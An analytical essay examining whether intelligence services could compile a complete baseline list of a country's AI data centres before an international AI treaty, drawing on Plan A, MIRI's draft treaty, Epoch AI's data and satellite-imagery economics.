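# Could intelligence services locate every AI data centre in a country before a treaty?

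## The claim and what it assumes

Companies train and run advanced AI systems on specialised chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. Two governments that wanted to limit AI development by treaty would therefore have something physical to count. Some proposals for a treaty between the United States and China rely on this fact. They also assume that before the talks end, each side's intelligence services could list all the AI data centres on the other's territory, except any that are hidden. On this view, the job resembles what public researchers already do with satellite images, building permits and news reports.

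An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic inside AI models. Nvidia's H100, a common example, costs about $40,000, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Phones and laptops are a poor substitute. Alexander estimates that the largest training run so far on hardware scattered across different places was about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. A search for serious AI capacity can therefore ignore consumer electronics and look for buildings.

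An AI data centre is a building or group of nearby buildings that runs such chips under a common owner or operator. Analysts state its size in H100-equivalents or in IT power. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one H100, so a site whose chips are faster than the H100 has more H100e than chips. IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Open-source analysis means estimating these quantities from public or purchasable material, such as tenders, permits and commercial satellite images. States can also use national technical means, the arms-control term for their own satellites, intercepted communications and other ways of watching a country that is not cooperating.

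### Who makes the claim

One such proposal is *AI 2040*, subtitled Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The team offers its year-by-year scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI that outdoes the best humans at everything) by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence forever but can slow it down enough to be ready.

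In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander gives his own view of how the two governments would find each other's chips. He wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a listed co-author. He describes a deal in which the governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, establish where all the existing chips are, and move both into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may enter. He thinks finding the existing chips is only slightly harder than controlling the new ones. Most of them are in data centres that are hard to hide because they are the size of small cities and use entire power plants' worth of electricity. Customer records from Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and others would lead to the rest. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

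The 98.5 per cent figure is a percentage of chips, so it could be correct even if most data centres were missing from the list. An imaginary country might have nine sites of 100,000 H100e each and a hundred sites of 1,000 H100e each. A list of the nine big sites would cover 90 per cent of the country's computing power (its compute coverage) but only about 8 per cent of its sites (its site coverage).

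The figure also assumes that a deal is already in place. In Alexander's account, the tracing is part of carrying out the deal, when both governments have agreed to it and can order chip companies to disclose their sales records. Before signature, each government could demand those records only from its own country's companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China.

Customer records, even if fully open, would not cover smuggled chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The evidence in indictments and investigative reporting alone points to nearly 300,000. The paper's median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's computing power. On that median, searchers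 who had located every legally imported and every Chinese-made chip would still have to locate more than 95 per cent of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5 per cent overall. The 98.5 per cent estimate could still hold, because smuggled chips may well sit in large data centres that satellites can see, and because Plan A's deal comes at the end of the decade, when the smuggled share could be quite different. But in China, searchers would have to rely more on visible buildings than on customer records.

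Kokotajlo has since put the point differently. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his late-July interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that a state could declare. This also describes where the computing power is, but foreign intelligence services may not have found every site that a government could declare.

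The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) comes closer to the claim about intelligence services. Its draft treaty is much stricter than Plan A and would prohibit large-scale AI training. Article V obliges the parties to bring every cluster above 16 H100e into monitored facilities. MIRI's commentary on the article expects verification to be straightforward for large data centres because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. It points to the sites' physical footprint, their power draw and the appearance of many of them in public reports. These reasons are sensible, but none of them is a count of the sites any service has found.

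MIRI is less confident about finding smaller sites. It considers data centres of 100,000 chips easy to find and those of 10,000 probably also fairly easy. At 1,000 it is unsure, and below 100 it expects real difficulty. Its treaty, however, covers clusters as small as 16 H100 equivalents (H100e), 625 times smaller than the smallest site it thinks intelligence services could probably locate (around 10,000 H100e). Domestic authorities, watched by international inspectors, would look for the clusters in between, using compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians and, if they suspected concealment, the police. All of this presupposes a treaty in force. MIRI thinks the large sites could be located in days or weeks, and it suggests allowing ten days to centralise and declare everything above 100,000 H100e, then thirty more for everything above 10,000. It proposes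 these stages partly because intelligence services would be improving their detection in the meantime.

Kokotajlo's team has given a figure for chips, and MIRI has expressed confidence about large sites. Neither goes as far as the full claim, which is that a foreign intelligence service, working without help, could locate every non-concealed AI data centre in a country before the treaty is signed.

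### Why a state would want the list before signing

The United States and China do not trust each other, so each must be able to check that the other is complying with a treaty, as Kokotajlo argued on the Lawfare podcast in August 2026. Under a treaty on data centres, each side would declare its sites. Inspectors could then monitor the declared buildings, but this would not reveal any buildings left out of the declaration. To find those, each state needs an independently compiled list of the other's sites, called the baseline list.

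Suppose Chinese officials declare 60 sites, the American baseline list has 50, and 45 appear on both. Of the five that only the Americans listed, some may be false positives, such as ordinary data centres without AI chips, and some may be real but too small for the treaty to cover. Any others are omissions that the American negotiators can ask about. The 15 sites that only the Chinese listed give the Americans a first idea of how much their own search missed.

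Even an incomplete list can be useful, provided the other side doesn't know what is on it. If the list holds 80 per cent of a country's sites, and the government leaves two sites off its declaration at random, the chance that at least one of the two is on the list is 96 per cent (1 − 0.2²). But a government that meant to cheat would leave out the sites least likely to have attracted attention, so the true chance of catching it would be lower, perhaps much lower.

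Timing matters because the list affects the decision to sign. A government with a good baseline list can check the other side's draft declaration during the talks and insist on an explanation if the entries do not match. Otherwise, it has to accept limits on its own industry before it learns whether the declaration was honest. Inspectors may well find the missing sites eventually, but by then the government will have lost some of its bargaining power.

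### What has to be true

The claim assumes, first, that large sites are hard to miss. There is good physical reason to think so. Epoch AI, which maps data centres from public sources, identifies them in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, which are bulky and usually stand outdoors. But these features only help if someone examines the right image. If Epoch's analysts cannot find a data centre by searching published images, they turn to text such as permit documents, which often give a more precise address. This can locate a site once there is a lead, but it is less clear how well it works for a site that has produced none. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes public information on these facilities as often incomplete or opaque, despite the attention they get, and presents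 satellite imagery as one tool for checking it.

The claim also assumes that public methods would work in a country that publishes less. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch's researchers search for sites in the United States using satellite images, building permits and other local legal documents. It is unclear how many of these documents a foreigner could read in China. Analysts would also have to read the satellite images somewhat differently, since Epoch notes that substations in China are often inside a rectangular building, whereas American ones usually stand in the open. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, expect China to deliberately hide both its strengths and its weaknesses in AI. They also expect it to pool its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more, which would make the most important sites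 larger and, other things being equal, easier to see.

There is some evidence that the methods work in other countries. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider and the American nonprofit SCSP, includes a map of AI data centres in China and case studies of individual sites. The map shows that outsiders can find some Chinese sites, but nobody can tell from the map alone what fraction they found.

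The claim also assumes that intelligence services do at least as well as public analysts. In principle they should, because a service can buy the same satellite images and read the same tenders, and it can add intercepts and human sources that no research institute has. But this holds only if somebody has given the task to enough people with the right training, which outsiders cannot check. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", which suggests that the agencies do not yet have the full capability. MIRI's remark about services improving their detection along the way suggests the same. Neither is proof, since the people who know the state of the work cannot publish it.

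The remaining assumption is that "non-concealed" sites, the ones nobody is hiding, hold most of the country's computing power. If any of the other assumptions fails, the list has gaps and the claim is false. The claim can still be true if this one fails, but the list would be of little use because it would omit hidden sites with at least half the computing power. The 99 per cent that Kokotajlo cites does not settle the matter, as a large site can be secret. Smuggling gives owners a motive for secrecy even without a treaty, since a company that bought its chips on the black market has good reason to keep quiet about them. It may hide only the chips and leave the building in plain view, or it may also hide what the building is for, which makes a big difference to a foreign service trying to draw up a list.

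### When a site counts as concealed

The claim that intelligence services could find all the non-concealed sites is circular if "non-concealed" only means that the service found the site. Suppose a service completes its list, and a large data centre that is not on it later comes to light. A defender of the claim can reply that the site must have been concealed, since otherwise the service would have found it. If that reply is always available, the claim can never be wrong, even if the service found only three sites out of three hundred, or none.

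Concealment should be defined by what the owner or the government did, regardless of whether the search finds the site. A site is non-concealed if nobody has tried to hide its existence or purpose from foreign observers, even if nobody has publicised it. For example, a plain hall on an industrial estate might have ordinary permits and no press release. If an intelligence service overlooks it, that counts against the claim, however obscure the hall was. If the operator registered the same hall under a false purpose, or put up a roof to keep the cooling units out of satellite images, the site is concealed and falls outside the claim. Putting a substation inside a building is not concealment if the local grid company normally builds them that way.

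A government might close its tender databases to all foreign readers for reasons unconnected with AI, which would make every data centre in the country harder to find. It makes most sense to still count these sites as non-concealed unless somebody took steps to hide the particular site or AI data centres as a class. Otherwise every site in a closed country would count as concealed, and the claim would again be impossible to disprove there, even though the proposals depend on it for that country.

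Applying the definition requires some knowledge of whether anyone intended to hide the site, which outsiders often lack when it is first found. They can still look for signs of concealment, such as a false entry in a company register, a cover story, or construction that makes sense only as camouflage. If they find none, it is fair to presume that nobody was hiding the site and the searchers overlooked it.

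## Deciding what has to be found

Even if no sites were hidden, "every AI data centre" would have no definite meaning until somebody set a minimum size. AI chips run on campuses that draw as much power as a city, but also in rented halls, university machine rooms and single racks at start-ups. An intelligence service could list every campus and still miss nearly all the small sites, so whether its list is complete depends on the minimum size.

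### Minimum sizes in the proposals

MIRI's draft treaty has the lowest size threshold. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would cover any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s if the chips are in one place, share a fast network connection or work together on a task. Three ordinary servers in the same building, with eight H100s each, would be covered. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, and very few individuals own that many.

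The 16-H100 minimum follows from the draft's limits on training, which are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in a training run. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a cluster below the minimum would have to run for more than two years to break the ban. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are even harder to find, but they accept that the minimum might have to drop to 8 H100e.

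Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set a much higher threshold in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They design verification for activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, because checking smaller ones could mean intruding on consumer hardware. They think a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might also be practical, since the leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025. However, they count chips in many places as one cluster if a single organisation controls them. An organisation with 5,000 chips could therefore fall under their rule even if it split them among twenty rooms of 250.

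Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives another figure, 100 MW, which comes from experience of searching rather than from a treaty. Large data centres tend to get into the news, but Epoch's analysts warn that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list have roughly 800 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt of IT power, so a 100 MW site with recent chips holds around 100,000 H100e, some 6,000 times MIRI's minimum.

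These minimums require different searches. At 100 MW, searchers mostly look for very large buildings with heavy electrical equipment. A few thousand chips need only a few megawatts and fit in one hall of an ordinary commercial building. Under Baker and colleagues' rule, searchers must also find out who controls that hall. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kW before overheads.

Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial images as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of 10,000 H100e or more, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no use at 100. They rate monitoring of electricity use as useful only at 10,000 and above. For clusters of 100 H100e, they rely largely on methods that need a treaty in force, such as compulsory reporting and inspections. Before a treaty is signed, a foreign service can still use informants, whom Scher and colleagues rate as only somewhat useful at any size, and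 any sales or smuggling records it can obtain.

Even with a treaty in force, registering the small clusters would take a long time. The paper's timetable allows one day for clusters above 10,000 H100e, ten days for those above 1,000, a hundred days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. The draft treaty gives governments only 120 days to declare everything, which is hard to reconcile with that timetable. The claim that intelligence services could find every non-concealed site before signature is almost certainly false if the minimum is 16 H100e, but it is at least worth testing if the minimum is 10,000.

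The right minimum also falls over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a treaty that began with a minimum of 10,000 H100e would need to lower it to about 1,100 after two years and 370 after three to restrict the same capabilities. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by banning research into better algorithms. Without such a ban, the list would have to include smaller data centres every year, so a service that prepares its list well before the talks should search below the minimum it expects.

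### Counting sites and counting computing power

Site coverage excludes sites below the minimum size, so a government can raise it by raising the minimum, without finding any more sites. Compute coverage stays the same, because the country's total includes the computing power in sites below the minimum.

Suppose a country has 10,000 MW of IT power across 470 sites, all with the same kind of chip: 10 campuses of 500 MW each, 60 mid-sized sites of 50 MW each and 400 rooms of 5 MW each.

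| Smallest site the search can find | Sites found | Share of all sites | Share of all power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 10 | 2% | 50% |
| 50 MW | 70 | 15% | 80% |
| 5 MW | 470 | 100% | 100% |

A service that found every site of 50 MW or more would have located 80 per cent of the power and about 15 per cent of the sites. Its list would be complete for a treaty with a 50 MW minimum. But a 5 MW room with recent chips holds the equivalent of around 5,000 H100s, well within the "thousands" of chips in Baker and colleagues' rule. Under that rule, the same list would be missing 400 of the 470 sites.

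Measuring compute coverage also requires defining the total, because not all chips are in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were operating. The rest were in transit or awaiting installation. Even a complete list of working data centres would have covered only 60 to 80 per cent of all chips sold.

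Epoch's own list is the best evidence on the real spread of sizes. It has 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power, ranging from under 50 MW to 1,246 MW at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Colossus 2 and four other sites account for 28 per cent of the listed power: the Amazon campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle (1,037 MW), Stargate Abilene (824 MW), Meta's Prometheus (676 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (636 MW). The remaining 94 sites average 120 MW.

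Epoch estimates that the roughly one hundred sites on its list held 46 per cent of the world's operating AI computing power in early December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. This supports the idea that AI computing power is concentrated. The list is much less informative about the rest, because Epoch mostly looks for the biggest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. If the missing sites had as much computing power per megawatt as the listed ones, there could be about 370 of them at 50 MW each or 3,700 at 5 MW each. The number of sites a search has missed has to be estimated separately, but finding 3,700 small sites would be a very different job for an intelligence service from finding 370 larger ones.

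Scher and colleagues are more confident, and think that relatively few facilities house the vast majority of AI chips. To project how fast a treaty would register chips, they assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which there are many small clusters and a few enormous ones. They fitted the distribution to a published dataset. The big sites' share of computing power depends on the distribution's exponent, *a*. When *a* is above 1, sites at least ten times the minimum size make up a fraction 10⁻ᵃ of all sites and hold a fraction 10¹⁻ᵃ of the computing power. With an exponent of 1.1, they are 8 per cent of the sites and hold 79 per cent of the power, while with 1.5 they are 3 per cent of the sites and hold 32 per cent. A dataset that lacks small clusters tends to make computing power look more concentrated than it is.

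Concentration by owner is easier to establish but helps less. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but each can spread its share over dozens of sites. Finding the sites that the best-known AI developers use would not be enough either, since the five with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total between them.

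The mix of data centre sizes may also be different in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. One site does not establish a pattern, but a minimum size that suits American campuses might exclude important Chinese sites.

### How much to know about each site

An entry on the list might be only a location with a building that could be a data centre. High power use alone would not show what the building is for, because aluminium smelters and desalination plants need comparable amounts. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every smelter to make sure it has not become a secret data centre. To confirm a site's purpose, analysts have to show that it is a data centre and that it runs AI chips.

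The operator of a data centre can remain unknown even after the site has been found. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, from its competitor xAI. A satellite image would look the same whichever company was using the chips, and Epoch notes that such arrangements are often secret.

Capacity is easier to estimate from outside. Epoch's analysis suggests that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch usually works out the number of chips from the power estimate and from records of which chips the owner was buying at the time, so an error in the power estimate carries over to the chip count.

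MIRI's draft would require far more than this from governments. Their registers must give each cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, serial numbers where available, and the connections between the chips, and must be updated at least every 90 days. No foreign service could compile such a register from outside, but a baseline list needs only a precise location for each site, a confirmed purpose, and a capacity estimate good enough to show whether the site is above the minimum. Without all three, negotiators could not credibly ask why a site is missing from a government's declaration.

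If the treaty adds up chips across sites, as Baker and colleagues' definition does, intelligence services would need to identify who operates each site. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether twenty small rooms belong to twenty companies or to one.

The search needs some margin below the minimum size. If a service's estimates have errors like Epoch's, and overestimates and underestimates are equally common, it would put one in ten sites of exactly 100 MW below about 71 MW. If it dropped every site it estimated at under 100 MW, it would miss about half of the sites of exactly that size. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer for a different reason. A government could combine a small violation at its declared sites with another at undeclared ones, so they give the example of checking for each kind of violation at half the treaty's limit.

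Capacity estimates also give a rough check on the declared sites. If a government declares 50 MW at a site and foreign analysts estimate 150 MW, the gap is too large to be ordinary error, though a gap of 20 per cent would mean very little.

### Missed sites and false positives

Once a treaty gives inspectors access, a false positive usually does little harm. Scher and colleagues point out that anyone inside a data centre will recognise it at once, so one visit can rule out a warehouse or a smelter. Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification, and moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown only if doubts remain. A missed site triggers none of these steps, because nobody knows to ask about it.

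False positives do more harm before signature. The other side can refuse a visit, and negotiators who ask about several ordinary warehouses will find it harder to get an answer about a real site. They may also reveal how their service compiled the list. Even after signature, inspectors have limited time. If they could clear twenty sites a week, a thousand false positives would occupy them for about a year. A list used to choose targets would have to be more accurate than one used to ask questions, because an error could be disastrous. That use is conceivable under MIRI's draft, since MIRI expects that parties might have to destroy chips if a country persists in violating the treaty.

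The treaty's purpose determines how many missed sites and false positives are tolerable. Under a pause on large training runs, very few missed sites are acceptable. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100e could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, and a single 5 MW room from the invented country could do it in two or three. The service should therefore keep doubtful sites on its list and accept many false positives.

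If the treaty caps each country's total computing power, an error matters in proportion to its size. In the invented country, missing one room would lower the estimated total by 0.05 per cent, and missing a campus would lower it by 5 per cent. A false positive raises the estimate by as much as missing a site of the same size lowers it, and could lead to an unfounded accusation that the country has exceeded its cap. The two errors deserve about equal weight under such a cap, and the bigger danger is that errors mostly fall in one direction. For example, a search that missed all 400 rooms would put the total 20 per cent too low.

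A monitored build-out, such as Plan A's system of licensed data centres, can tolerate more missed sites as long as new chips go to monitored places. Epoch estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. If growth continued at that rate, an overlooked tenth of today's stock would amount to about 1 per cent of the total after two years. Scher and colleagues reject this reasoning for their own treaty, because the same number of overlooked chips would remain and could still train a dangerous system. The shrinking share is reassuring if the threat is that one country will outpace the other, but not if a fixed number of chips is enough for a catastrophe. Better algorithms would also make that number smaller each year.

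## Finding candidate sites

No public database lists all the world's data centres, so searchers must build their own lists from incomplete sources. Epoch AI publishes its method as well as its results, which makes its search the easiest to examine.

### How Epoch AI finds a site

Epoch AI's analysts usually first learn of a data centre from company announcements, news outlets, social media posts, other organisations' databases or Epoch's own earlier research. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, was already in an older Epoch database of AI chip clusters. The data firm Aterio had reported the Goodnight data centre, and the New York Times alerted the team to Amazon's sites in Mississippi. Once they have a lead, the analysts collect permits, company documents and satellite images.

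Searches also uncover some sites by accident, usually near one that is already known. A search for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, also uncovered sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Many new data centres cluster near large power lines and fibre-optic networks, so the area around a known site is a good place to look for others.

Different sources become available at different stages of a project, and permits are often the first detailed evidence. American developers have to apply to local authorities before they build, and many authorities put the applications online. Nearly every data centre needs an air quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute, and the application may include the address, the owner, the number of planned buildings and even blueprints. Tax agreements can give similar details, as one did for Goodnight. Grid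 operators sometimes announce large new customers, many of which are data centres. But Epoch warns that plans change after the permit is filed, and that some places publish no permits.

Satellites can detect a project as soon as builders clear the land, though at that stage nobody can tell what they are building. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) used satellite images to follow the construction of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, much like many other building sites. The developer, Khazna, announced the project five months later.

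In the FAS's sequence of construction stages, the cooling units and substations that distinguish a data centre from a warehouse come after the roof and outer walls, just before the operator starts testing. A typical data centre takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. An image search without any leads would therefore find most sites only when they were nearly finished, whereas permits could reveal them a year or more earlier.

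Company statements can come at any time and vary a lot in usefulness. A 2024 report by Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips, which satellite images could not have shown. Elon Musk's posts helped Epoch's analysts conclude that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2, according to notes quoted by 404 Media. Other statements are closer to advertising. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures at Ajman were complete, but the FAS found that an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations.

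### How much of the world Epoch covers

Epoch AI's list of frontier data centres had 13 sites, all in the United States, when it launched in 2025 (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). It had grown to 75 sites across North America, Europe and Asia by August 2026, and to 86 by the September update. The latest edition has 99.

| Date | Sites on the list | Estimated share of world AI computing power |
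|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

The rise from 15 to 46 per cent is somewhat exaggerated because Epoch changed what it was measuring. At launch it compared the 2.5 million H100e at its 13 sites with the roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered. It now compares its sites with the smaller total of deployed computing power. If 60 to 80 per cent of the delivered chips were running, as Epoch estimated for the end of 2025, the launch list covered 21 to 28 per cent of deployed computing power. The share still roughly doubled in a year, even though the world total also grew fast.

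That growth makes it hard to keep up. If the world's AI computing power were still tripling every year, it would have risen by about a quarter between the September and December estimates, and Epoch's total would have had to rise by the same proportion to stay at 44 per cent. Some of that rise comes from sites already on the list, which keep expanding.

Epoch has not tried to cover everything, so the missing 54 per cent does not measure how often it failed to find a site. Its rules exclude most sites that opened before 2024 and projects where construction has not begun. A large data centre that opened in 2022, and that its owner later filled with AI chips, could be missing even if Epoch knew about it. The rules also set a lower minimum size abroad than in the United States, to reduce the list's bias towards American sites.

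The rest are sites that Epoch would include but has not found or has not yet analysed. Its explanation is that some data centres, especially smaller ones, are so obscure that no news story, rumour or database mentions them. It doesn't say how much of the gap comes from obscurity and how much from its rules. A shortage of analysts' time seems to be a large part of the problem. The older database, which relies mainly on public disclosures and media reports, has more than 500 clusters and supercomputers. Many of these may be small, old or already on the new list, but Epoch evidently has more leads than it has analysed in detail. A state with fifty analysts could probably do much better than 46 per cent using the same sources, though Epoch's figures don't show how much better.

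The 46 per cent is also a worldwide average, and the list is heavily American. Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa account for 37 of the 99 sites. The foreign entries include two large campuses in Malaysia and Huawei's data centre at Horinger in China. Epoch's list could therefore cover most of America's AI computing power but only a small part of another country's.

### What the commercial trackers claim

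Two companies claim to track many more data centres than Epoch does. One is the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells a database to cloud companies, chip makers and investors. On its *Datacenter Industry Model* product page, SemiAnalysis says it tracks more than 5,000 facilities belonging to over 200 companies. Another version of the page gives a figure of more than 6,000, and an older one more than 3,000. Its listed sources are similar to Epoch's: property records, permits, power usage, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images, which its analysts read with the help of software.

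These numbers are difficult to compare with Epoch's 99. SemiAnalysis counts data centres of many kinds, including ordinary cloud facilities, and most of its 5,000 may contain few AI chips or none. According to the older page, the database covers "major buildings" in China, among other countries, which is a much weaker claim than covering all of them. Outsiders cannot check the entries because, according to the FAS, SemiAnalysis sells its model and does not publish it. The company also has an interest in advertising a large number. But some of its customers run data centres and would notice errors about their own sites, a check that most public lists lack.

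SynMax, which sells satellite analysis to energy traders and investors, has published more that outsiders can examine. Its *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* says that its Vulcan service uses weekly satellite images to monitor 886 campuses, with 4,711 separate units and a total capacity of 372 GW. Most of this capacity can't have been built yet, since SynMax counts only about 10 GW of new capacity in the nine months to June 2026. The sales page describes a service for the United States, so Vulcan offers little direct help with China.

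SynMax also says in its *Vulcan Holiday Update* (2025) that it monitors by satellite over 95 per cent of the capacity listed by IIR Energy, a firm that compiles databases of industrial projects. This figure does not measure SynMax's coverage of all American data centres, because IIR's list could be missing many of them.

SynMax's test of its forecasts gives some idea of how much IIR misses. The company took the 168 projects on the 8 September 2025 list that were due to open by the end of June 2026, totalling 11 GW. Only 5.5 GW of this opened on time. About 10 GW opened in total, and 5.3 GW of it came from projects not on the September list. The figures do not quite add up, but either way about half the new capacity came from projects that were missing nine months earlier. If a data centre takes 18 to 30 months to plan and build, companies must already have been planning nearly all of the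 missing projects in September, and many had probably started building.

This is the best evidence here of how a professional list performs in an open country, and it isn't encouraging. However, some of the missing projects may be at sites that were already listed. SynMax's *Stop Guessing, Start Knowing* (2025) says that over half of planned expansions are at existing locations, so an analyst might have listed the campus and missed only its newest building. SynMax also ran the test itself, partly to persuade customers that lists go out of date without its weekly images. Even so, a treaty negotiator who relied on a nine-month-old list could have been unaware of half the capacity that had opened since.

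### Confirming a lead and searching a whole country

Most of these successes began with a lead. When Epoch's analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and noticed buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings matched an Amazon data centre the team had already identified in Indiana.

The news report narrowed the search to about 1,900 square kilometres, an area about 5,000 times smaller than China. It also reduced the amount of evidence the analysts needed. Because they knew the county contained an Amazon data centre, a row of buildings in Amazon's usual style was very likely to be it. In a search of a whole country, the same row might be a data centre or some of the many thousands of warehouses and factories.

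The FAS author, a trained imagery analyst, concludes that satellite imagery is "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". Even very large data centres may look too generic to recognise unless somebody already knows where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is slightly more positive. It rates satellite detection of data centre construction as highly feasible within a year, but says the images may not be enough to tell data centres from other industrial buildings and are unlikely to show which ones run AI chips.

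Finding sites is difficult partly because more detailed satellite images cost more. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images of nearly all land. They photograph each place about every five days, according to Resource Watch, an environmental data platform, although clouds often block the view. Each pixel covers 10 metres by 10 metres. The building Khazna planned at Ajman, with a footprint of 100,000 square metres, would fill about 1,000 pixels and be easy to see. At the same ratio of power to floor area, a 5 MW hall would be a pale rectangle of about 50 pixels. The fans on a large cooling tower are around 5.5 metres wide, too small to make out.

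Analysts need images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less to recognise the equipment around a data centre, and less than 30 centimetres to recognise the small fans on some cooling units. Companies such as Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor sell images this detailed. According to the FAS, prices range from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a single image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Buyers can get a recent image of almost any place, and SynMax gets one every week for each campus it monitors.

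China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so one complete set of satellite images would cost $144 million at $15 per square kilometre and $2.9 billion at $300. Such a large buyer would surely get a discount, and a government with its own satellites would pay for analysts and satellite time instead. But no research institute could afford the full set, and the images would start going out of date immediately.

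Searchers can leave out most of the country, because a large data centre needs roads, workers and a lot of electricity. If they bought images of only the most suitable 5% of China, such as industrial zones and the land around major substations, the cost would fall to between $7 million and $144 million. They would miss any site outside that area, so this approach depends on how well they can predict where companies build.

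Analysts' labour is less of an obstacle than the price of the images. If an analyst needed only ten seconds per square kilometre, one pass over all of China would take about 27,000 hours, or a year's work for 15 people. Ten seconds is enough to notice a campus of ten large halls in a desert but not to examine an industrial district in Shenzhen.

### Searching by computer

Software, rather than people, could search the images. Researchers have built such systems for other kinds of infrastructure, and they work best on things with an unmistakable appearance. In *SolarNet*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network that found 439 solar farms in China. The farms covered nearly 2,000 square kilometres, an average of about 4.5 square kilometres each, which is 45 times the planned footprint at Ajman. Few other things resemble their long rows of dark panels.

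*Global Renewables Watch* (2025) extended this approach to solar installations and onshore wind turbines worldwide. It still needed a second model to remove false positives, and it checked the results by comparing the total capacity in each country with figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency. Nobody could make the same check for data centres, because there are no official national totals. Even in the United States, which has published monthly data on power plants since 2015, SynMax found no equivalent for data centres.

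The volume of data is large but manageable. When the mapping company Development Seed searched for high-voltage electricity towers for the World Bank, it had to process tens of millions of small images for each country. These towers become recognisable at about half a metre per pixel. At that resolution, covering China would take nearly 600 million square images, each 256 pixels wide.

Automatic detection of data centres is less advanced. The FAS calls it "primarily conceptual at present", because a developer would need many training images and a reliable way to exclude other industrial buildings. SemiAnalysis has said it is training a neural network to extend its tracking to "every datacenter across every country", but it has not opened the model to outside testing. There seem to be no published accuracy figures for a detector tested on real data centres, including the two most important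 measures, recall (the share of data centres that the detector flags) and precision (the share of flagged buildings that are data centres).

Precision would probably be the greater problem, because data centres are so rare. Suppose a country has 600 large data centres and a million other large buildings. The first number is realistic for China, which had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023 according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025); the second is invented. Suppose also that the detector flags 95 per cent of the data centres and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other buildings.

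- Real data centres flagged: 0.95 × 600 = 570
- Other buildings flagged: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000
- Precision: 570 ÷ 10,570 = 5.4 per cent

A detector that correctly rules out 99 per cent of warehouses would therefore still be wrong about nearly 95 per cent of the buildings it flags. If an analyst needed half a day to check each one, checking them all would take about 24 person-years. High-resolution images at $500 each would add $5 million to the cost. For even half the flagged buildings to be data centres, the detector would have to misidentify no more than one ordinary building in about 1,750. Analysts would still need to check most of the 570 data centres for AI chips.

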